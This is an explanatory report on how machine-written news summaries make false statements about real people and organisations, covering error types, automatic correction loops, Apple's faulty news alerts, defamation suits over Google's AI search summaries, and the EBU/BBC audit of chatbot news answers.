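# False statements about real people and organisations in machine-written news summaries, and the limits of correcting them afterwards

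## What a machine-written news summary is and how it gets corrected

A machine-written news summary is a short text that software generates from one or more news reports. Phones display them as alerts, search engines place them above the results, chatbots give them as answers, and some publishers print them at the top of an article. Most now come from large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word.

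Machine-written news summaries usually read smoothly, but some contain false statements about real people and organisations. For instance, a summary may say that an official has been charged with a crime when police have only interviewed them. One safeguard is post-editing, in which a person or another model corrects the summary after a model has drafted it, in one or more rounds. Whether post-editing can catch a mistake depends on the source text and the kind of mistake.

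### Copying sentences and writing new ones

Extractive summarising copies the most important sentences from an article and joins them together. Abstractive summarising writes new sentences, either by rephrasing the article or by using words that never occur in it (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*). Early summarisers were extractive, and their output was often disjointed. Language models made abstractive summaries fluent enough for everyday use.

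An operator gets a summary from a language model by giving it the article and an instruction. The instruction can be very short. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that is given the document followed by a cue such as "TL;DR" and continues the text from there. The model converts the text into numbers, computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, picks one and adds it to the text, then repeats the process until it picks an end marker. Current models can summarise without being trained specifically for it, according to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), though keeping their summaries consistent with the source remains a challenge.

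That procedure never compares a finished sentence with the article. Maynez and colleagues point out that the classic way to train a summariser rewards it for reproducing a human-written summary word by word, and a model can score well while getting the facts wrong. Suppose a summary of a fraud story begins with "Detectives". "Questioned", "arrested" and "charged" are all likely next words, because all three are common in crime reports. The article in the model's input will normally make the right verb the most likely, but it does not rule out the other two. Developers now add further training to make accurate statements more likely. Google, for example, rewards the model behind its AI Mode search feature for statements that its inputs support.

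Copying whole sentences cannot introduce a wrong name or verb within a sentence, as Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) observe in *Extractive is not Faithful*, so any errors must arise between sentences. One of their examples is an article about Mount Everest. It begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit, then adds that they do leave their trash, and continues, "That's why" a group from the Indian army plans to collect the waste. An extractive program copied the first and third statements but left out the second, so the summary gives the climbers' failure to reach the summit as the reason for the clean-up.

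Some systems combine extraction and rewriting. *Where did you get that?* (2025) describes an experiment on summaries for analysts in which a program first extracts the most important text and a GPT model then rewrites it to make it more readable. Extraction limits the text the model works from, but the model can still add words that aren't in the source.

### Alerts, article summaries and search summaries

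Products use the same technique to condense quite different material. The smallest is the phone alert. Apple (2024) tuned a model with about 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to summarise notifications on the device, training it on summaries that larger models had written and a filter had screened for quality. Models that run on phones are still small. In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation with one on-device model of 3 billion parameters and another of 20 billion, which activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

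The alert feature condenses what Apple calls "long or stacked notifications". iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* explains that if three alerts from one app are waiting on the lock screen, the software summarises the previews of all three. The model therefore works from a headline and perhaps a line of text for each story, without the full article, and has to fit unrelated stories into a few words. Apple suspended the feature for news apps after a run of errors. 9to5Mac reports that since restoring it in iOS 26, Apple has labelled summarised news alerts "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".

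A summary of one article has the simplest source, because the model receives the whole text. In June 2025 the BBC began publicly testing summaries of this kind, which appear as short bullet points in a box called "At a glance".

Search summaries such as Google's AI Overviews draw on many pages at once, as do chatbots when they look things up. Google's system runs several related searches for each question, a technique Google calls query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, might lead to an extra search for "best herbicides for lawns". The system then retrieves pages from the search index and generates a single answer with links. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (Janakiraman and Ghoraani, 2025) uses the terms "multi-document" and "query-focused" for this kind of summarising. Unlike summarising one article, it requires selecting among sources and resolving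 contradictions between them. It can also create false statements about people. If two accurate pages describe different people with the same name, an answer that merges them will be wrong about both. When a chatbot answers without looking anything up, it has no source text, so readers can only check its answer against the facts themselves.

### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if it states only what its source text supports. A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. The following article, including the people and organisations in it, is invented to show the difference.

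> Detectives questioned Ruth Amble, finance director of Westmere Hospital, as a witness on Tuesday in a fraud inquiry into Pellow Supplies, which sells the hospital surgical gloves. They spoke to Amble in her office. Last month they arrested Pellow's owner, Joan Crale. She denies inflating invoices. Westmere will close its eye clinic in June because patient numbers have fallen.

"Detectives questioned Westmere Hospital's finance director as a witness in a fraud inquiry into a supplier" is a faithful summary of the article. If the reporter made a mistake and the detectives had in fact spoken to the hospital's head of purchasing, the summary would still be faithful to the article but would be false, and comparing the two would not reveal the mistake. Search summaries have the same weakness because they rely on web pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns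 that unusual searches may bring odd responses, since AI Mode reflects what relevant pages contain, and that both AI Mode and AI Overviews may misinterpret a page or miss its context.

A summary can also add a correct fact that its source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues examined a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentioned the year of the election, but both the journalist's own one-sentence summary and a language model's version correctly gave it as 2016. The addition was therefore factual but not faithful to the article. The model's sentence also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no Conservative MP of that name existed.

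Researchers disagree about whether a summariser should be free to add true information that is not in the article. Maynez and colleagues would allow it where background knowledge improves the summary. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, count anything that a reader could not deduce from the article as an error. The stricter rule seems better for claims about what a named person did, because a reader cannot tell a true addition from an invented one by reading the summary or checking it against the article.

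The research literature uses its terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues note that some papers use "factuality" and "faithfulness" interchangeably, and many "factual consistency" scores measure only agreement with the source. "Hallucination" also covers two kinds of error, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a report of a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A faulty summary placed the earthquake in central Italy, which contradicts the article (an intrinsic hallucination), and added a claim that at least seven people died, which the article neither supports nor contradicts (an extrinsic hallucination). The wrong region may have come from a later mention in the article of a deadly 2009 earthquake in central Italy.

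### What can go wrong in a sentence about a person

FRANK, a benchmark built by Pagnoni and colleagues, is a set of machine-written summaries in which human annotators marked each faulty sentence and the type of fault. Pagnoni and colleagues call these faults factual errors, but they judge each one against the article, so the faults are lapses of faithfulness. Some types occur within a single statement, some occur in the links between statements, and others involve material that can't be checked against the article. The table applies these types to the invented hospital story.

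| Error type | Faulty summary | What the article contains | Effect on Ruth Amble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity error: the claim belongs to a different person, organisation or attribute | "Detectives arrested Ruth Amble last month." | An arrest, but of Joan Crale | Severe |
| Predicate error: the right party, but the wrong action or event | "Detectives charged Ruth Amble in a fraud inquiry." | Questioning as a witness | Severe |
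| Out-of-article error: added information | "Westmere Hospital has suspended Ruth Amble." | Nothing about a suspension | Severe, unless it happens to be true |
| Circumstance error: wrong time, place or manner | "Detectives questioned Ruth Amble as a witness at a police station." | An interview in her office | Slight, a hint of custody |
| Coreference error: a pronoun points to the wrong party | "Detectives questioned Ruth Amble in a fraud inquiry. She denies inflating invoices." | A denial by Joan Crale | Severe, because a denial implies an accusation |
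| Discourse link error: a false connection, here of cause | "Westmere will close its eye clinic because detectives questioned its finance director." | Falling patient numbers as the reason | Considerable, since she takes the blame for the closure |

FRANK has a seventh type, for grammar so broken that the sentence means nothing. That one is unlikely to hurt anybody.

The sentence with the coreference error, "She denies inflating invoices", is copied exactly from the article. An extractive program could therefore make the same error by copying that sentence and leaving out the one before it.

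Errors of the same type can do different amounts of harm. "Pellow Supplies sells the hospital surgical masks" also contains an entity error, but it would not lead to a lawsuit. An error can also harm an organisation. "Detectives are investigating fraud at Westmere Hospital" replaces the supplier with its customer and does not name Amble, though most people who know the hospital would soon think of its finance director. The distinction between types is not always clear. If a summary says detectives questioned Amble "as a suspect", one annotator might label the error a wrong attribute of a person and another a wrong circumstance of the interview, but the correction is the same.

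A more serious gap is that a summary can mislead even when the article supports every word. "Detectives questioned Ruth Amble in a fraud inquiry" omits "as a witness", so many readers will take Amble for a suspect. The summary is still faithful by the strict definition, and it fits none of FRANK's types. Zhang and colleagues included a category for such cases, "other misleading information", which covers summaries that follow from the source but leave a wrong impression through what they select. Apple acknowledged the same risk when it introduced its summaries, noting that they occasionally remove important nuance. The risk is especially high in alerts, which have the least room for a qualifying phrase.

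### The correction loop

Automatic post-editing divides the work between a critic, the step that judges whether a draft is faithful to its source, and an editor model, which rewrites a draft that the critic has rejected. One language model can fill both roles under different instructions. Run in turn, they form a correction loop:

1. A model drafts a summary of the article.
2. The critic receives the article and the draft, and returns a verdict. This may be a plain yes or no, or a score with a pass mark.
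3. If the draft fails, the editor model receives the article and the draft and produces a new version. Its instructions may require it to point out the faulty words, or name the type of error, before rewriting.
4. The new version goes back to the critic.
5. The loop stops when the critic accepts a version or when the number of rounds reaches a fixed limit.

A draft might read, "Detectives charged Ruth Amble, finance director of Westmere Hospital, in a fraud inquiry." The critic rejects it. The editor model corrects "charged" to "questioned" but mistakenly makes Amble the finance director of Pellow Supplies. Because a rewrite can introduce a new error, the critic checks it again. If the critic rejects this version too, a second rewrite might give "Detectives questioned Ruth Amble, finance director of Westmere Hospital, as a witness in a fraud inquiry into Pellow Supplies", and the loop ends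 there. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, tested a loop like this with a limit of five rounds.

Designers can build the critic in several ways. Huang and colleagues describe one family that uses textual entailment, in which a model estimates whether the summary follows from the article. In another, one program writes questions whose answers are names and key phrases in the summary, a second program answers them from the article, and a third step compares the two sets of answers. The question "Whom did detectives arrest last month?" would yield Ruth Amble from the faulty draft in the table and Joan Crale from the article. More recent systems prompt a large language model to judge the summary directly. Counting shared words, the traditional way to score summaries, is of little use here. Huang and colleagues cite the sentences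 "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii", which differ by one word and mean opposite things.

Repairs vary in difficulty. An entity error can often be fixed by substituting one name for another, which Lee and colleagues give as a reason why most earlier correction systems concentrated on entities. A predicate error may require rewriting the sentence. Deletion is the safest repair for an out-of-article error, since the article contains nothing to replace it with. Some systems instead retrieve evidence from the web and revise the summary to match it. Only these systems have any chance of detecting a mistake in the article itself, and they depend on what the search returns.

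Two quantities describe how well a loop works. The miss rate is the share of faulty summaries that the critic wrongly accepts. The residual error rate is the share of all summaries that are still faulty when they leave the loop. It includes both the critic's misses and any faulty versions the system releases because the rounds have run out. A designer could instead have the system withhold those versions or pass them to a person.

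In a newsroom, a human editor does the work of both the critic and the editor model. In the BBC's pilot, journalists generate each summary with a single approved prompt, then review and edit it before publication, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). Unlike a loop confined to the article, a human editor can telephone the reporter or the hospital, and can put "as a witness" back because leaving it out would be unfair to Amble, even though no sentence in the draft was unfaithful. But somebody needs time to read the text between drafting and publication. The BBC has that time because it prepares one summary of an article for all its readers. A phone condenses whatever alerts are waiting on one person's lock screen, and a search engine generates an answer when somebody types a question, so any correction before the text appears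 has to be automatic.

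## Cases in which summaries said false things about named people and organisations

Apple released its notification summaries in October 2024 and brought them to Britain that December. By the middle of January 2025, the summaries had included false statements about at least seven public figures, and Apple had switched them off for news apps. Google's search summaries have since led to lawsuits in Canada, Germany and the United States. In some of these cases, both the true headline and the false summary survive, while others rest only on one person's account of what appeared on a screen, or on a complaint that no court has tested.

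### Apple's false news alerts

The alerts in the table appeared on iPhones as if a news organisation had sent them.

| Outlet and date | What the outlet had reported | What the alert read | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 21 November 2024 | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" | Predicate error: a warrant becomes an arrest |
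| BBC News, December 2024 | Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had an angry outburst outside a court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Predicate error: an invented event |
| BBC News, 3 January 2025 | Luke Littler had won his semi-final at the world darts championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Predicate error: a semi-final win becomes the title |
| BBC Sport, 3 January 2025 | A Brazilian tennis player's openness about being gay had influenced the sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Entity error: the wrong player |

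The summary of the Netanyahu alert left out the essential word "warrant". Ken Schwencke, an editor at the American investigative site ProPublica, posted a screenshot of it. The phone had merged three New York Times alerts into one, and the other two were about the actor Jussie Smollett and the politician Matt Gaetz. The BBC could not verify the screenshot and the New York Times declined to comment, so Schwencke's screenshot is the main evidence for the case.

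The evidence for the Mangione alert is firmer. Luigi Mangione was accused of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reproduces the original notification next to Apple's version. The original began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and also mentioned his fight against extradition. Apple's model shortened this to four words, which said that Mangione had shot himself. The original headline contains his name and the word "shooting", but nothing in it suggests that he shot himself or anyone else that day.

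Merging several alerts does not obviously explain this error. Apple's software correctly summarised the other two items in the stack, which were about Syria and South Korea. Those accurate summaries may well have made the false one easier to believe.

Apple's AI alert that Luke Littler had won the darts final was false for less than a day. He had won his semi-final on Thursday night and was due to play the final on Friday evening, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. He went on to win the final, but the alert had still credited the BBC with announcing the result before the match started.

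Within hours, a different alert in the BBC Sport app correctly listed Littler as facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, but also included the false statement about Nadal, who is Spanish. The word "Brazilian" fits João Lucas Reis da Silva, the player in the BBC's story, so the software seems to have attached his nationality and sexuality to a more famous name. The model either mixed up two stories, if another alert in the stack mentioned Nadal, or supplied his name from associations it had learned in training. The published screenshots do not show which.

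The BBC's headlines and the New York Times report were all accurate, so the errors were failures of faithfulness. A critic with access to the original notifications would have had enough information to reject the summaries. The Netanyahu alert is perhaps the hardest of the four to catch, because both of its words have an obvious counterpart in the source.

### From a promised label to a red warning

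The BBC complained to Apple after the Mangione alert in December. Apple declined to comment and did not respond to the complaint until 6 January 2025, after the errors about Littler and Nadal. It then said that the feature was optional and still in beta testing, and that it was using feedback from users to improve it. Apple also said an update "in the coming weeks" would make clearer when the text on the screen was its own summary. An icon already marked the grouped alerts, and users could report a bad one. Apple has not disclosed how many reports it received.

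Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, objected that labelling "just transfers the responsibility to users". Britain's National Union of Journalists called on Apple to remove the feature, and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, said it was "clearly not ready".

The objection about responsibility seems largely right, though a label does tell the reader that the wording is Apple's. A reader who doubts a summary can open the stack and read the original alerts. But Apple offers summaries so that people can "scan for key details" without doing that, and a reader has little reason to doubt a short, plausible sentence beside the BBC's logo.

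Errors continued after Apple promised a label. In mid-January, Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, posted an alert that had appeared under his paper's name. According to Pearl's *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (2026), the alert falsely stated that Pete Hegseth, the nominee for defence secretary, had lost his job and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio. The next day, another alert stated that the Senate had confirmed Rubio's successor as a senator, although that choice belonged to the governor of Florida.

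Apple suspended the summaries a day later for all apps in its "News & Entertainment" category. In other apps it put summaries in italics to set them apart. The BBC welcomed the suspension. Reporters Without Borders asked Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee this other than human oversight.

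Apple restored news summaries without eliminating the risk of errors, first in a test version of iOS 26 in the summer of 2025 and then for everyone that September. Users now choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and the set-up screen shows a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also describes an option to report a faulty summary.

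Apple has explained little about what it changed in the model. A month after the relaunch, a writer for 9to5Mac had found no reports of new controversies. The writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps but could not recall any since the feature returned. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one person's recollection of the summaries on one phone.

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published in February 2026, examined how Apple's on-device model summarises ambiguous text. For example, a message might mention a doctor and a nurse and then contain the sentence "she was late", without indicating which of them was late. A faithful summary would leave that open. Across 70,000 ambiguous scenarios involving professions, 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In a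 further 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size.

These are coreference and entity errors like those in the previous section, and AI Forensics wrote the scenarios to provoke them. It acknowledges that real notifications may be worded differently, and AppleInsider considers the reliance on ambiguous pronouns the study's biggest flaw. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary news alerts contain such errors. Apple also announced newer models in June 2026. The test does show that the February model sometimes filled a gap in its source with an unsupported claim about a person.

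In August 2026 the red warning was still in place, and Apple was reportedly negotiating with publishers for news to use in Siri, its voice assistant. Pearl, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes multiyear deals with a possible nine-figure budget. Licensed articles would give the software more to work from than a line of preview text, but they would not remove the problem, because the headlines behind the false alerts were already correct.

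### Ashley MacIsaac and a man with the same surname

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia, was due to perform on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The First Nation confronted him with a Google search summary that wrongly called him a sex offender, and cancelled the concert. He said the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). He later alleged in a lawsuit that the summary also said he was on the national sex offender registry.

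According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, MacIsaac says the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin identifies that man as a Newfoundlander in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*. If MacIsaac is right, the summary attributed the other man's criminal record to him.

This kind of mistake is harder for a critic to catch than the one in the Mangione alert, because the source pages do contain the convictions, attached to somebody called MacIsaac. The critic would also have to work out from details such as a first name, an age or a home town that the pages described two different people.

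The exact wording of the summary is known mainly from MacIsaac's account, and the list of offences differs slightly between his December interview and his statement of claim. The central facts have better support, since the First Nation publicly apologised and acknowledged that it had cancelled the concert because of incorrect information. "We deeply regret the harm this caused to your reputation and livelihood," it wrote, in a message quoted by iNFOnews.ca.

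Google Canada's spokesperson, Wendy Manton, responded that AI Overviews change frequently to show the most "helpful" information. She said that when the feature misinterprets a page or misses context, Google uses the example to improve its systems and may take action under its policies. This is a reasonable description of how an operator fixes a product, but such fixes do less for someone who has already lost a booking. MacIsaac complained in his lawsuit that Google had neither apologised nor published a full retraction.

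He sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million. He claimed that Google had defamed him by publishing false and damaging statements about him. He also claimed defective design, arguing that Google knew, or should have known, that its product could return untrue information, and was liable for the resulting losses. He also argued that Google should not face less liability than it would if a human spokesperson had made the same allegations.

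No court ruled on MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google. Ridder reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) that MacIsaac's side filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, which ended the case and gave no reason. Neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it. The withdrawal is not evidence that the summary was accurate or that Google paid a settlement.

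### The Munich publishers and whose statement a summary is

A court in Munich addressed the question of responsibility after two publishing companies objected to a Google search summary that linked them to scams. The companies own twelve publishing brands between them, mainly in technology and history, according to the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026). The link was false. The warning notice behind it concerned a different company, which is suspected of illegal practices.

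The publishers sent Google a warning letter, but Google did not correct the summary at first. The publishers then obtained an injunction in 2026. In its defence, Google relied on the protection that German case law and the European Union's Digital Services Act give to search engines. A search engine that passively lists other people's pages is not directly liable for what those pages contain. It becomes liable only if someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act. Google argued that its summaries should have the same protection because it had not adopted the third-party content as its own.

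The court disagreed. It found that the search summary, unlike a list of links, contained "independent, new, and substantive statements", and that some of these did not appear in the search results.

The strongest part of the decision is its reasoning about remedies. When an ordinary search result links to a defamatory page, the injured party can take action against the page's author. In the Munich case there was no such author, because the linked pages had not accused the publishers of anything, and complaining to their owners would have achieved nothing. Only Google could change the system that had produced the accusation, so if Google were not responsible for it, the publishers would have had nobody to hold responsible.

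That argument works less well when a search summary accurately repeats a false statement from another page. There is then an author to sue, and Google's comparison with a list of links becomes more plausible. A court following the Munich reasoning might treat the two situations differently, although a reader may not notice the difference because both produce the same confidently worded paragraph at the top of the screen.

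Google challenged the ruling in June 2026 (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). MediaPost expects the case to affect other AI platforms (*Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). For now, the ruling is one court's finding about one summary, and a higher court could narrow or reverse it.

### Unresolved lawsuits in the United States

James Keene's suit against Google raises a similar dispute in a federal court in Illinois. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out the complaint's allegations. The court record did not yet show an answer from Google.

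According to the complaint, Google stated in May 2025 that Keene was serving life without parole "for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". The complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A later version allegedly said he was serving life for murdering three women. *Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession in prison from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A mix-up between the two men would explain the error, but nobody has established that one occurred.

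Keene alleges that he told Google the claims were wrong, but that its search summaries kept making false claims about him until at least late September 2026. One from June 2026 allegedly described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. If these allegations are true, fixing or removing one answer did not stop the system from generating a similar one later. A newspaper can correct an article once and keep the corrected version in its archive, but a search engine generates a new answer when somebody asks again, perhaps in different words and from different pages.

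A question similar to the Munich one arises in American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information provided by others. A false sentence written by the service's own software does not fit that description well, particularly if no linked page contains it. Even if a court lets a lawsuit continue, the plaintiff may still lose.

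The same caution applies to the case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google over false statements he attributes to its chatbots. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google lost its attempt to have the case dismissed on 24 July 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a legal claim. The decision therefore did not establish that Google defamed Starbuck. It left open who saw the statements and whether they believed them, how much a warning about errors protects the company, and what counts as fault when software writes the statement. Fault is particularly hard for well-known plaintiffs to prove, because American public figures must show that the publisher knew a statement was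 false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a chatbot's answer can appear without any Google employee having read it. A complaint that tells the company about the error might make fault easier to prove, at least for later repetitions.

### The person, the outlet and the reader

A false summary can harm the person it names, the news outlet that appears to have published it, and the reader who believes it. Which of the three suffered most varies from case to case.

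MacIsaac lost a concert. He told The Canadian Press that the accusation made him fear for his safety when he went on stage a few days later, and that he did not know how long it would follow him. The Munich publishers faced a threat to their commercial reputation, which a summary can damage without naming any of a company's staff. There is little public evidence that the alert about Littler harmed him. Confusing two tennis players is much the same technical error as confusing two men called MacIsaac, but the harm depends more on the seriousness of the accusation than on the size of the mistake.

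Apple's alerts most clearly harmed the news organisations. The BBC had written accurate headlines, but its name and logo appeared beside false ones. Reporters Without Borders called this "a blow to the outlet's credibility". The BBC also had no practical way to check the text before it appeared. It noted that most people's summaries are probably unique, so its editors could not look up what a particular reader had seen or send that reader a correction. Keene's complaint describes a similar harm to Wikipedia, if Google did credit the site with a statement it never contained.

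False summaries can also harm the readers who rely on them. In the MacIsaac case, the First Nation took the summary as a serious warning about a performer and cancelled an event. It wronged a musician it said it valued and had to apologise publicly. It would be harsh to blame the organisers for worrying about a reported sex offender, though checking the linked articles might have revealed the confusion.

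A remedy that helps one of these parties may do little for the others. Apple's "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" label helps the BBC by showing who wrote the sentence, and it gives readers a reason to be careful, but it leaves the false statement about Nadal in place. Correcting a search summary protects future readers but does not reach someone who has already cancelled a concert. An injunction can stop a company from repeating a claim, usually after the damage has begun. The First Nation's apology probably did more for MacIsaac's standing with the people who had wronged him than an unannounced change to Google's answer could have.

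### How these cases come to light

A false summary becomes a documented case only if somebody notices it, recognises that it is false and keeps a record. Schwencke and Fowler were journalists who knew the news well enough to spot the errors on their own phones. MacIsaac learned about the summary of him only because the First Nation confronted him with it. If the organisers had quietly booked another musician, he might never have learned why. A job applicant or prospective tenant could also be turned down without learning why, and would be less likely to attract a reporter's attention.

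The known cases lean towards famous people, large news organisations and dramatic accusations. A summary that turns a witness into a suspect by leaving out two words may do real damage to a local official without producing a viral screenshot. Lawsuits are also selective, because they cost money and lawyers prefer claims with obvious harm.

For the same reason, the cases cannot show how often summaries are wrong. Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices, according to AppleInsider, and Apple has published neither the number of news summaries it produces nor the number of complaints. The few known false alerts could reflect one serious error in ten thousand summaries or one in ten million. When Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza in 2024, the company called such answers "isolated examples", a description that a collection of screenshots can neither confirm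 nor refute. Similarly, the quiet month after Apple restored its feature may not mean that there were fewer errors, since people may have stopped posting errors that no longer surprised them.

Whatever the courts decide about Keene and Starbuck, the First Nation's apology and the BBC's paired screenshots are enough to show that a summariser can turn accurate reporting into a false statement about a real person, with consequences offline. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to choose the questions or articles in advance and check every answer, including those nobody would have complained about.

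## Audits of news answers and summaries in public use

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the largest audit of this kind, putting the same 30 news questions to four chatbots in 14 languages. The journalists who rated the answers found a significant problem in 45% of them. Many of those problems were missing or irrelevant links, and 20% of the answers contained a significant factual error or misquotation. Three audits from 2026 add evidence about Google's search summaries, day-to-day changes in answers, and how chatbots and search engines handle propaganda.

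### The EBU and BBC study

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries each put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not select them for difficulty. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The common questions produced 2,709 usable answers, and local questions added by some broadcasters brought the total to just over 3,000. The headline percentages cover only the answers to the common questions.

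The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. On each criterion they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader, while smaller errors counted as "some issues".

| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue | Example |
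|---|---|---|
| Sourcing: whether the linked pages support the claims | 31% | Perplexity credited the German broadcaster ARD with describing Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, which the linked report did not do |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office |
| Context | 14% | Copilot described the salvage of the yacht Bayesian but left out the death of a diver, which had delayed the work |
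| Separating opinion from fact | 6% | Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact |
| Editorialising in a broadcaster's name | 6% of answers that referred to the broadcaster's material | ChatGPT called Donald Trump's methods "simplistic" and credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had not used the word |

An answer counts towards the 45% if it has a significant issue under any one of these criteria, so a true answer with no links is included. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It had significant sourcing problems in 72%, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants, and this raised the overall figure. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

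Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) makes the natural mistake of treating 45% as the share of erroneous answers. The 20% for accuracy is closer to what most people mean by an erroneous answer, though it also covers misquotations. Without the separate question about quotations, the EBU's raw counts give 464 answers (17%) with significant inaccuracies and another 840 with minor ones, so 48% had at least a small factual fault. The journalists rated whole answers and did not count the statements in them, so none of these figures is a rate of false statements.

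Two features of the design probably affected the results in opposite directions. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The EBU suggests that this may explain why Gemini wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" above links to other organisations. That would have inflated the sourcing figure. On the other hand, many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better material than usual.

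The raters also had an interest in the outcome. They were judging how commercial products treated their own employers' journalism, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against a particular company, but raters could still be too harsh on all of them. To guard against this, each broadcaster's project team rechecked that there was clear evidence for every fault rated significant. This check was better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the first rater had missed. Some errors probably were missed, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

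### Misquoted and misdescribed people

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. A misquotation is an unusually clear case of a false statement about a named person, because it attributes particular words to them.

Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the British union Unite, said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity changed her wording to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation", which is close in meaning. The same answer included quotations attributed to Unite and Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

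Other answers changed who had said something, or how strongly they had said it. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported this as a remark about a "stupid" trade war, so ChatGPT seems to have put quotation marks around their paraphrase. Another ChatGPT answer attributed a description of the Ukraine minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited article correctly attributed it to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which did not appear on the page it cited.

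A simple program could catch some of these errors by searching the cited page for the exact quoted words, at least when the answer and the page are in the same language. It would reject the Graham and Orbán quotations but pass the Zelensky one, which appears in the article but is attributed to the wrong speaker.

Errors outside quotations could be just as unfair. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT stated that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation began during the appeal. The error makes the police look as if they had waited for the court's ruling before acting, and the BBC's evaluator called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot implied a causal link between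 the controversy and his resignation as a presidential adviser.

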